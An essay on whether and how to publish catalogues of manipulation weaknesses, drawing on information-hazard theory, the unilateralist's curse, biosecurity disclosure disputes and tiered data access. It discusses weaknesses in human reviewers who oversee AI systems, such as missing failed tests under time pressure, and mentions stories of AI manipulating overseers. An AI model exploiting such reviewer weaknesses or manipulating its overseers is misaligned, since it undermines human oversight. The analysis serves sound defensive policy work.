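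A "template" here is not a form letter that a scammer could fill in, which would be a data hazard. Bostrom means something that people copy without an explanation, such as a rival firm's way of organising its work or the personality of a bad role model. Stajano and Wilson's five narrated scams are partly a template hazard, since a reader can pick up a swindler's manner from them as well as his method. Stories of AI systems that manipulate their overseers are another example if a language model learns to imitate them. (When Tice and colleagues tested stories of badly behaved AI, they did fairly little harm.)

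An entry that only names a weakness is an idea hazard, and it becomes a data hazard as it gets closer to giving a procedure for exploiting that weakness. An entry that measures the weakness falls somewhere in between. Its effect size also adds to the attention hazard, because a reader can compare entries and pick the strongest.

A catalogue may still be worth publishing despite these hazards. Bostrom set out to list the ways true information can do harm, not to estimate how often it does. He says that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard, because information can be so beneficial that people still produce and share too little of it.

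### Whether compiling known facts can do harm

Bostrom argues that listing weaknesses can help an adversary even when, as people who publish catalogues often say, everything listed was already public. There are countless ways to hurt people, so an adversary has to search for the ones most likely to work. A defender who writes down his own greatest weaknesses has done much of that searching for the adversary.

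*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples of harm caused by drawing attention to a threat. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons were useful, and developed its own. Much later, American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioterror programme. Japan and al-Qaeda each learned what their enemies feared, without learning a technique.

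A general catalogue of manipulation does little to alert attackers to a new target, because swindlers already know that deceiving people is profitable. A catalogue about the people who supervise AI systems might do more, because an attacker who had only thought about breaking into the software would learn from it that the supervisors are worth attacking too.

A catalogue saves a manipulator more searching if it shows which techniques work best. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy lists hundreds of entries with only a rough rating of maturity, so a manipulator would still have to do most of the searching. A propagandist would gain much more from Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of strategies for changing political opinions than from a bare list of the same strategies. But people who design courses for reviewers also need this information about effectiveness.

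In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) takes a stricter view than Bostrom. He discusses a team that assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from commercially made DNA. Specialists already knew this was possible, but most other people did not until news articles about the experiment spelled out its implications. Esvelt argues that every citation of a public hazard makes dangerous details slightly easier to find, even if each one seems harmless. He deliberately cites no sources for his remark that anyone with an internet connection can look up the genomes of deadly viruses.

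Applied to manipulation, Esvelt's rule would rule out most catalogues, since compiling and citing known weaknesses is what they are for. But the rule depends on how much damage one reader can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people read a catalogue and 100 of them are fraudsters, each of whom uses it to steal £1,000 more than he otherwise would. The victims lose £100,000, so the catalogue breaks even if it saves its honest readers about £1 each. Nobody could justify publishing a virus this way if one reader might kill millions of people with it. (Breaking even in total could still be unfair, because the people who lose money are probably not the people who read catalogues.)

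Lewis and colleagues' advice also depends on who the likely misusers are. Defenders can share easily discovered facts widely when the misusers are few and sophisticated, because they probably know those facts already. But if the misusers are numerous and unskilled, publicising even easy discoveries can be risky, because many of them would never have made those discoveries themselves. Fraud involves both kinds of people, from the scam compounds to a teenager trying his first scam, so no single recommendation for a catalogue follows from this advice.

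Trying to suppress a catalogue that is already public would probably make matters worse. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. It became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

### When one publisher is enough

Suppose that ten research groups have found the same new weakness, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that publication is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group publishes is

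*P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%*

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Even if all ten groups are careful and well-meaning, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits went on to strip large areas of farmland.

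In the paper's model, each group's estimate of the value of publishing equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of that error, a single group will wrongly publish about 16% of the time. With four groups, the chance that at least one publishes is about half.

Real research groups read the same journals and have the same reasons to publish, so their mistakes are not independent. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the 65% would fall to 10%. The true figure for most fields presumably lies between the two.

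Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies, the most natural of which is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may be impossible when the groups don't know of each other, or when describing the finding would itself release it.

A group can also correct its own estimate by asking how good publication would look if everyone else who could publish had decided against it. Sensible bidders at an auction make a similar correction when they offer less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually someone who has overestimated it. In one version of the model, each group should publish only if its estimate of the benefit is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero when there are two groups, or at least 1 standard deviation above zero when there are four.

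The groups can instead agree on a shared way to decide, for example by deferring to an existing institution or taking a majority vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would help, because it brings the chance of a wrong release back to 10%. A majority vote does far better. If the mistakes are independent, six or more of the ten groups will be wrong together only about once in 7,000 cases. A group that cannot safely contact the others can imagine how they would vote and abide by the result.

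Giving every group a veto would cause the opposite error. If publication would be beneficial and each of ten groups has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block it. At that rate, an editor who let any of ten advisers veto an entry could lose about 228 of 350 beneficial entries.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not favour their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed the hopelessness of the American position in Vietnam, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasises this admission. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right better than those who did damage. They also suggest that scholars in the past may have been so deferential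 that they benefited from a push towards acting alone.

The unilateralist's curse matters for catalogues only when a weakness is not yet public. Deference to authority was described in print long ago, and an editor who leaves it out can't change that. But a laboratory that finds a new weakness in how reviewers read test results should consult a few others before publishing. It would also need them to agree to wait, because its own silence achieves little if another group publishes. In the example with ten groups, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine will publish anyway.

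### Advice from biologists

Lewis and colleagues offer three principles: before starting work, predict whether it will produce dangerous information; consider how much the result would help good and bad actors; and release it in the way that puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage. They judge the danger by what the information adds to what is already widely available. This is the same as measuring marginal uplift, so the principles transfer to manipulation fairly easily.

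According to more detailed information-hazard guidance, many attacks require several pieces of knowledge, and the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous to publish. For a phisher, that piece is more likely to be a detail of the target's work than a psychological principle. For someone attacking an AI company's approval process, it might well be the weakness itself. Information can also become more dangerous as other tools improve, including AI systems that can turn a named weakness into a plan.

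Lewis and colleagues also say that uncertainty about a danger is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. That is sensible for viruses, where a mistake could do enormous harm. It is a weak reason to withhold an entry on guilt trips, because the harm would be limited even if it were badly underestimated, and withholding the entry leaves people less protected.

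One of their cases shows how secrecy can preserve an error. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and a journal let them withhold its genetic sequence because no treatment was known. This limited how many groups could work on one. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, they found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that an existing antitoxin did work.

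This is an even greater concern in psychology. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology experiments, and only 36% of the repeats produced a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. A secret catalogue of newly discovered weaknesses would probably contain many that do not exist. An AI company could spend time defending reviewers against an effect that disappears in a larger sample, and outsiders would be unable to catch the mistake.

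Esvelt's main proposal is that experts review certain experiments before anyone runs them, in confidence if the plan itself is dangerous. He and his colleagues did something similar with gene drives, which spread an engineered change through a wild population. Before publishing, they consulted specialists from several fields, who agreed that the technology would be hard to misuse. He says that if anyone had done the same with horsepox, the advisers might have suggested testing the virus as a vaccine without mentioning where it came from.

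Early review suits research on manipulation because an experiment that confirms a weakness also creates information that might need protecting. Advisers could suggest testing a safer review procedure instead and publishing only how well it works. They could also catch a badly designed experiment before it produces a frightening but false result.

Other biologists have tried to limit how far a demonstration goes. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find a gap in the screening of DNA orders to take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* argues that showing something is possible is not a good enough reason to do it, because the same reasoning could justify creating a new pandemic risk merely to prove that it exists.

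For a catalogue, information-hazard norms recommend naming the weakness but leaving out the script for exploiting it. That is good advice for most entries, because readers seldom need a working attack to learn to protect themselves. It applies less well to the research behind an entry. A biologist can often confirm a gap in screening from theory, but a psychologist usually has to test a weakness on people, which requires some kind of manipulative message. She can still use a mild one and leave its wording out of the published entry.

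### The dispute over the bird flu papers

In February 2003, well before horsepox, a group of 32 journal editors asked colleagues to withhold data that could help someone develop biological weapons, according to Park in *New standards for publication of sensitive research*. The editors also wanted papers to include enough detail for other scientists to check the results. In 2011, two papers on H5N1 bird flu made it very hard to do both.

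H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in the United States altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier described his work at a conference in Malta that September and submitted it to *Science*, while Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

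The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for an opinion. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power over publication. In December 2011 it voted unanimously that the journals should publish only if they removed the details needed to repeat the experiments, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board did not intend to withhold those details from people with a legitimate need for them.

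Someone therefore had to decide who those people were and send them the missing parts. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that both journals had agreed in principle to the cuts if the US government set up a system for this. No such system appeared. In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization and called for full publication.

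The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 in favour of Fouchier's. Its members had come to think the work was less dangerous than it first seemed. Board member Ken Berns gave another reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. There was no good international way to pass the details to those who needed them, and no agency was willing to create one.

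The Dutch government temporarily held back Fouchier's manuscript under its export-control laws, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). Both papers came out in full that year. More than a decade later, *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* concluded that scientists had never resolved the controversy.

The dispute suggests that anyone who wants to release part of a catalogue should first decide who will get the rest and how. That might be feasible for a weakness in AI oversight, because the people who need to know about it work for a limited number of companies and public bodies. It would not work for techniques of everyday fraud, because anyone with a telephone has a legitimate need to know about them. Withholding those details from the public would mainly take protection away from people who have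 no employer to brief them.

It also shows that secrecy works badly when it comes late. By the time the board voted, Fouchier had already told the press that his virus was probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. Anyone could then learn which experiments to look for from the six months of argument that followed. A researcher who has presented a new human weakness at a conference has likewise lost most of the chance to keep it secret.

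### American policy and the gap it leaves

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) replaced the previous administration's 2024 rules on dual-use biology. It prohibits federal funding for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. The scientist's institution, and then a single independent national body, must review any work that might fall into this category. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

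The policy is much less strict about publication. It says journals "should consider" setting up procedures to review risky papers, and that editors could give such papers more scrutiny than ordinary peer review. A summary under the same title from ASPR, the federal office that prepares for health emergencies, says the policy is not intended to stop researchers from publishing. However, the policy does count an information hazard among the possible consequences for society, and it lets reviewers require a plan for managing who receives the results.

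The restrictions on dangerous experiments concern biological agents, so they don't cover a catalogue of human weaknesses. The usual review of psychology experiments doesn't fill this gap either. Ethics boards at American universities protect the participants in a study, but under federal regulations on human research, they should not count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge among the risks. A board could therefore approve an experiment on how to mislead reviewers because the participants would be safe, without considering who might use the result.

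An AI laboratory could fill the gap by adapting *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation. Under this framework, researchers fill in a short form before a project starts, and those who see no information hazard answer only one question. The others complete a second form near the beginning of the project. Everyone repeats the assessment at the end, when they know what they have found. Reviewers score the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales. High-risk projects can often continue, with limits on publishing the methods or data.

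The staged review would suit a programme of research on reviewers' weaknesses, where most findings will be harmless and a few may not be. The scoring needs more care because the framework concentrates on hazards "of concern", which pose a significant threat to areas such as public health, agriculture and national security. A technique that makes thousands of frauds slightly more harmful might not seem to qualify, although the total loss could be large. The score should therefore reflect the expected total harm and not just the worst single event.

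### Norms among AI researchers

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, argued that AI researchers should take the dual use of their work seriously. It suggested exploring practices from other fields, including risk assessment before publication and sharing some results first with people who would use them for safety. When researchers could foresee harm, it asked them to warn those who might be affected.

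OpenAI tried a version of this the following year with GPT-2. It released increasingly large versions over about nine months, and when it published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Nobody can tell from this whether the delay prevented misuse or whether there was little to prevent. Staged release works for a model because people can study the risks in smaller versions first. A catalogue could similarly start with its mildest entries, but publishers could learn little from their reception about the effects of the more detailed ones.

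Conferences have mostly asked authors to reflect on the impact of their work. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required a statement on the broader impact of each paper in 2020 and replaced it with checklist questions a year later. Recent versions include a question about safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse, and authors can answer that there are none if they explain why. In 2021, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include many technology companies, recommended considering possible harms earlier in a project and creating a separate review process for risky papers.

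These norms suit the data and AI judges behind a catalogue better than its text. Companies commonly keep their strongest models on their own computers, where they can monitor use and cut off customers who misuse the models. A catalogue's publisher could do the same with a judge that scores manipulative messages, but not with a paragraph about reciprocity, because nobody can stop readers from using what they remember.

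People who work on AI risk also have their own habits, and many use Bostrom's vocabulary. The forum post *Types of information hazards* consists almost entirely of his definitions. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, has a wiki page on the unilateralist's curse that suggests making decisions as a group, discussing them with others beforehand or deferring to other members. For a catalogue, that would mean showing a draft to several people who disagree about publication.

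The Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI safety, has a page for posts about how to handle information hazards, with a request not to post the hazards themselves. This distinction works for a bomb design but hardly works for deference to authority, because naming that weakness already gives away most of what a manipulator could use.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, went further in 2018, announcing that it would keep most new results of its technical research private unless it had a specific reason to publish them. It mainly worried that its findings would speed up the development of dangerous AI. The same default could make sense for a newly measured weakness in AI oversight, at least until the companies affected have had time to respond. It would make little sense for knowledge that has been available in Cialdini's books since the 1980s.

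### Who holds the knowledge that nobody publishes

When researchers withhold information, those who keep it may have their own uses for it. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that insiders in a culture of secrecy gain status and power from their access to secrets and so see publication as a threat. Kantrowitz argued that openness, at least in peacetime, produces better results even if the only goal is military strength.

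With manipulation, the insiders would often be AI companies. A company that studies how a chatbot misleads people, so that it can prevent this, also learns what persuades its customers. It can observe far more conversations than any university, and it may make more money when people stay longer or buy more. If academics stopped publishing on human weaknesses, the company would still have its own research, but regulators, journalists and customers would have less to compare its products against. Harry Brignull's public list of dark patterns was useful because it gave outsiders something to compare products against, while the companies using those tricks already knew them.

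The companies keep this advantage after publication because they can read the journals too, but outsiders at least get the names of the techniques and some idea of how large their effects are.

Bostrom also sees a danger in making any exception to openness, because norms of honest reporting are fragile and people may abandon them more readily if everyone accepts convenient excuses for breaking them. He thinks this may be the strongest argument for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry, and points out that the argument itself concerns an information hazard.

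An AI company could easily use information hazards as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. Suppose it tests its reviewers and finds that they approve a third of the manipulative requests they see. Publishing the details might help an attacker, but publishing even the approval rate would embarrass the company and alarm its customers. If the company alone decides what counts as hazardous, it can withhold both by calling them hazardous. Someone without a stake in the company's reputation should therefore see the full result and decide whether publishing it would be dangerous.

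## Choosing what to release, and to whom

A researcher who has found a new weakness can publish everything, publish nothing, or limit the release by leaving parts out, telling some people earlier than others, or letting people use the material without giving them a copy. These limits all make misuse harder, but they also protect fewer people, and most of them let some of the restricted material get out.

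### Five ways to release an entry

Suppose a laboratory has measured how often hurried reviewers miss a failed software test. It now has a description of the effect, the pages it showed the reviewers, and a record of every decision they made.

The laboratory could publish all of this. Other researchers could then check the result and repeat the experiment, and people with no employer to brief them would learn as much as anyone else, but so would attackers. The laboratory would have no secrets to leak, but it couldn't withdraw the material later. Deleting a web page doesn't delete the copies, and a wiki normally keeps earlier versions of each page where any reader can find them.

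Researchers could publish the weakness, its size and a remedy, but leave out the test materials. Most readers would lose little, but other psychologists couldn't repeat the experiment. The materials can also turn up elsewhere, since psychologists often register their plans in a public archive before they start, sometimes with the materials attached, and a student may include them in a thesis. Even without them, a good chatbot might work out a usable procedure from a clear description of the weakness.

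A third option is to release the defence first, as in coordinated disclosure of software flaws. The laboratory would tell the companies whose reviewers have the problem and publish later. Companies it didn't think to tell would stay exposed in the meantime. The fix can also reveal the weakness. If several AI companies moved failed tests to the top of the page in the same month, an attentive attacker could guess why.

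Vetted access means checking who people are and why they want access before granting it. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) describes how this could work in biology, including how to set risk levels, decide who counts as a legitimate user and verify them. At the lowest of its four risk levels, a developer need not check anyone. The strictest checks include documents for each project and oversight by the user's institution. A developer can also keep the tool on its own computers and control its use, as companies do with their strongest AI models.

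That kind of control matters most for tools that can't refuse a request. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biological models don't represent a user's intent, so most of the safety has to come from outside the model. The same is true of a reward model that scores how persuasive a reply is, because it scores a fraudster's message the same way it scores a charity's.

Vetting users costs money, as does running a restricted-access service. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, warns that promotion committees reward public code and downloadable models, and that few would give credit for a managed release. *BioTIER* (2026) notes that neighbouring fields verify users through their institutions, but that nobody has done this systematically for AI and biosecurity. Checking affiliation would also exclude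 freelance journalists, and it would not stop a dishonest employee from copying whatever she was allowed to read.

Private circulation, the last option, usually means emailing a draft to people one trusts. It takes an afternoon and is a good way to get a second opinion. But it leaves no record of who has read what, and it favours people who already know each other. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each has an independent 2% chance of passing the draft on (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is about 22% with 12 recipients and 64% with 50.

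### Biosecurity Data Levels

The most developed plan for tiered access concerns viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting new biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from them. An overlapping team made the case for the plan in *Science* the same month, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026).

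The plan assumes that a model's abilities stay close to the content of its training data. Some evidence supports this. Developers left viral data out of the training data for two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, and both did poorly on tasks involving the missing viruses. When researchers later trained Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting them. Anyone who has the data can therefore undo the omission, which is a reason to control the data as well as the models.

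The last column of the table is an invented counterpart for data on manipulation and is not part of the proposal.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access | Possible psychological counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open | Named weaknesses and published effect sizes |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs and limits on bulk downloads | Large collections of persuasive messages, without results |
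| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species or escape detection | Proof of identity | Conversations with measured changes in opinion |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause illness or resist treatment | Approval of each use | Records of what led people to pay, sign or approve |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural strains | Screening in advance | Tested procedures against a vulnerable group |

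At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment, a locked-down computer system like those that already hold health records in England. They would send their code to the data, and a checker would inspect the results before they left the system. Researchers could train a model inside, but couldn't take it out if the data were hazardous enough.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that such environments are expensive, especially with enough computing power to train AI, so they want Congress to fund a shared one for small laboratories. They place data on what a virus does at a higher level than plain genetic sequences, but acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the levels will need redrawing.

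The access levels could also slow urgent research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that they might have restricted much of the early research on how mutations affected the virus. The proposal would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, but this would help only if it happened within days.

The framework remains a proposal. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed it, though Bloomfield and colleagues write only that the group endorsed data controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, the United States has no single law on biosafety and biosecurity, and enforceable penalties cover only certain listed agents and toxins. The White House's July policy takes a lighter approach to biological research that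 uses AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) explains that a group of agencies will monitor such research and that the government will keep funding it.

### What a psychological version would need

A counterpart for manipulation would need rules that people can apply without much argument. Bloomfield and colleagues want theirs to specify the virus family, the type of data and the quantity. The criteria for manipulation data could be whether the data link particular messages to what people then did, how many people they cover, and whether the finding is already public. A rule covering "data that could help a manipulator" would be too vague, since it would include most of social psychology.

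It would also have to consider two kinds of reader. The report's four levels of detail describe what an entry gives a person, whereas the biological levels describe what a dataset gives a model. In a conversation about the proposal, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discussed how AI could help novices and extend what experts can do. In manipulation, a script mainly helps a novice, while a large set of conversations and their outcomes mainly helps an expert who wants to train a persuasive model.

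The biggest difficulty is that data on persuasion are plentiful. Bloomfield and colleagues think data are a good point of control partly because biological data take money and expertise to produce. Persuasion data, by contrast, are a by-product of ordinary business. Every company that tests two versions of an advertisement collects some, and so do the scam compounds. Restricting the data held by universities would leave most of the supply unrestricted.

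A tiered scheme would make more sense for records of how reviewers supervise AI systems than for consumer psychology, because few organisations have such records. A trusted research environment could also protect the reviewers' privacy, as it does for patients. But the person checking the results would have a harder job than in medicine, because the most interesting result, such as which kind of request reviewers approve most often, may be what an attacker wants to know.

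The scheme would also need its own version of the outbreak exception. If fraudsters began using a restricted technique on thousands of people, keeping the warning signs secret would only help the fraudsters.

### What researchers have released so far

Google DeepMind released its test but not its model. Akbulut and colleagues published the wording of their one-sided information cards, descriptions of the invented funds and supplements, and the software that ran the experiments. They wrote only that they "aim to" release their data. They said they were sharing the materials to help others evaluate other models, and King hoped the toolkit would help protect the public. Outsiders can use Gemini 3 Pro but can't download it. Google applies the same restriction to all its leading models, and it has no particular connection with manipulation.

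The cards contain arguments for policies such as farm subsidy reform, so they are of little use to a scammer. The materials from the largest study of political persuasion are more sensitive. Hackenburg and colleagues published their code and the full text of the instructions given to models on how to persuade. They warned that people with little computing power could use the study's training methods to build highly persuasive systems, avoiding the safeguards on commercial models. They described the methods anyway, hoping to show researchers and policymakers where to look.

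The team kept the raw conversations private to protect the participants. These conversations were the training data for the reward model, so a misuser would probably want them most, but the team didn't withhold them for that reason. If someone found a reliable way to remove personal details, the privacy objection would disappear, and the conversations would be just as useful for training a persuader.

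The reward model stayed private because the researchers had no copy to release. They had trained it from GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which doesn't let customers download the resulting model. A team that trained an open model for the same job would have to decide whether to release it.

In an earlier, more open study, *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues published the raw data and the persuasive messages. GPT-4 and professional political communicators wrote the messages, so there were no private remarks by participants to protect.

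More of these decisions therefore seem to have been based on privacy and commercial practice than on estimates of misuse. Sabour and colleagues published the instructions for their manipulative agents and, unusually, discussed the risk and explained why they accepted it.

The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy also discusses the risk and calls publication "an open debate". Anyone can read the wiki, which includes a worked diagram tracing a text-message scam from its techniques back to the weakness behind them. It suggests that such relationships could show how to "tune" an attack to particular targets. However, the main page's headings for tools, scams and procedures so far contain only "More to come". Filling them in would take the catalogue from naming weaknesses to explaining how to exploit them. The editors could decide what belongs there before anyone writes it, which is much easier than removing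 it afterwards.

### Working a decision through

A publisher can set out the considerations as a sum:

*value of release = protective benefit − (added probability of misuse × its harm) − (added probability of harm through training data × its harm)*

Each term counts only the difference that publishing makes, so it excludes readers and swindlers who would have known the same thing anyway. The misuse term covers harm by people who read the entry, and the training term covers harm from models trained on it, even when the people using those models never read the entry.

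The table applies the sum to publishing three entries in full. The entries and all their numbers are invented. The first describes anchoring, a textbook bias. The second reports that reviewers with less than a minute per request often miss failed tests near the bottom of a long list. The third is a tested procedure for getting recently widowed pensioners to hand over their savings.

| | Textbook bias | New reviewer weakness | Tested procedure |
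|---|---|---|---|
| Protective benefit | £20,000 | £2,000,000 | £200,000 |
| Misuse | 1% × £200,000 = £2,000 | 5% × £50m = £2,500,000 | 30% × £5m = £1,500,000 |
| Training data | 0.01% × £1m = £100 | 0.5% × £50m = £250,000 | 2% × £5m = £100,000 |
| Value of release | +£17,900 | −£750,000 | −£1,400,000 |
| Probability of misuse that reverses the verdict | Above about 10% | Below 3.5% | Below 2% |

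The textbook bias is safe to publish unless the added probability of misuse is about ten times higher than assumed, which is hard to believe for something taught in every introductory psychology course. The estimate of the benefit is less certain. If hardly anyone learns anything from one more page on anchoring, the benefit could fall below £2,100 and the entry would do slightly more harm than good, though either decision would then matter very little.

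The decision on the reviewer weakness is much closer. Lowering the probability of misuse from 5% to 3.4% would change it from refusal to approval, and nobody can estimate such a probability to within two percentage points. When a decision depends on so small a difference, it is better to look for another way to release the entry than to try to refine the estimate.

Suppose the laboratory first briefs the companies that employ most such reviewers, which brings £1.5 million of the benefit. If there is a 1% chance that the briefing leaks and leads to the £50 million loss, the expected cost is £500,000, leaving a net benefit of £1 million. Once those companies have redesigned their pages, an attacker has fewer targets. Publication might then add £500,000 of benefit for everyone else, against a 0.5% chance of misuse (£250,000) and a 0.1% chance of harm through training data (£50,000), for a further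 gain of £200,000. Briefing the companies first therefore makes it worthwhile to publish the same entry, when it otherwise would not have been.

Briefing companies before publication helps only if they act on the briefing. If they ignore it, publication exposes them to nearly the same attack as it would have without the briefing, and the laboratory must again weigh protection against misuse. Before publishing, the laboratory should therefore ask the companies what they have changed.

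Publishing the tested procedure in full would have a positive value only if the probability of misuse fell from 30% to below 2%. That could happen if the laboratory had copied the procedure from fraudsters who were already using it everywhere. Even then, full publication might not be the best choice. A page for banks and families that described only the warning signs might bring £180,000 of the benefit. Subtracting £50,000 for a 1% chance of misuse and £5,000 for a 0.1% chance of harm through training data would leave a value of £125,000. With the table's other figures, full publication would be worth only £100,000 even if the added probability of misuse were zero. A release is therefore justified only if its value is both positive and higher than that of the alternatives.

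The sum weights every pound equally, although losing £5,000 hurts a widow more than it hurts a software company. Giving more weight to vulnerable people's losses would strengthen the case against releasing the procedure. It would also raise the value of the page of warning signs, which protects the same people.

### Who should decide

An author can reasonably decide alone about releasing the entry on anchoring. The other two entries need someone else's judgement, partly because people tend to think the effects they discover are important, and partly because of the unilateralist's curse.

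Bloomfield and colleagues seem to have thought about this in more detail than anyone working on manipulation has. They want an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, a committee at their institution or in their region would check the classification, and the board would handle the most worrying cases. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants.

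They also want guaranteed deadlines and an independent appeal. American committees that control access to genetic data can take months to answer a request, and scientists complain that some decisions look arbitrary. A committee on manipulation would be tempted to delay in the same way, because its members would be blamed for a harmful release but nobody would notice the people a withheld entry could have protected.

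An internal ethics committee chaired by outside academics supervised the Google DeepMind study. Two university ethics committees and a research assurance board at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, approved Hackenburg and colleagues' research. Committees like these could also decide what to release, provided someone asked them to consider people outside the experiment. For the reviewer weakness, the committee should include someone who tests security systems by attacking them, and for the procedure, someone who works with bereaved people. The company whose reviewers failed the test should give evidence but not vote.

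### Changing a decision afterwards

A publisher can release a withheld entry later but can't recall one already released, which is a reason to wait when new evidence is likely to arrive soon. The wait shouldn't be indefinite, because people go without protection in the meantime, and a restriction with no end date tends to last simply because nobody is responsible for lifting it.

A decision to withhold an entry should therefore include a date and a list of events that would reopen it. The committee might keep the reviewer weakness private for six months, but release it earlier if the companies fix their pages or another group publishes first. After six months, the committee would release the entry unless it gave written reasons for withholding it. If the committee releases the least detailed version first, it can still decide not to release the more detailed ones.

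A publisher has fewer choices once an entry is out, but she can still add a countermeasure, decline to add detail, and ask developers to leave the page out of future training data. Employers can also make the entry obsolete by changing the procedure it describes.

When a study is public, readers can learn of corrections to it. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, discovered an error in how they had filtered their data and revised their results on which manipulative cues accompanied changes in belief. A committee that keeps findings private has to make a special effort to pass on corrections. If a withheld weakness turns out not to exist, the committee should tell every company it briefed, since some may be redesigning their review pages because of the mistake.
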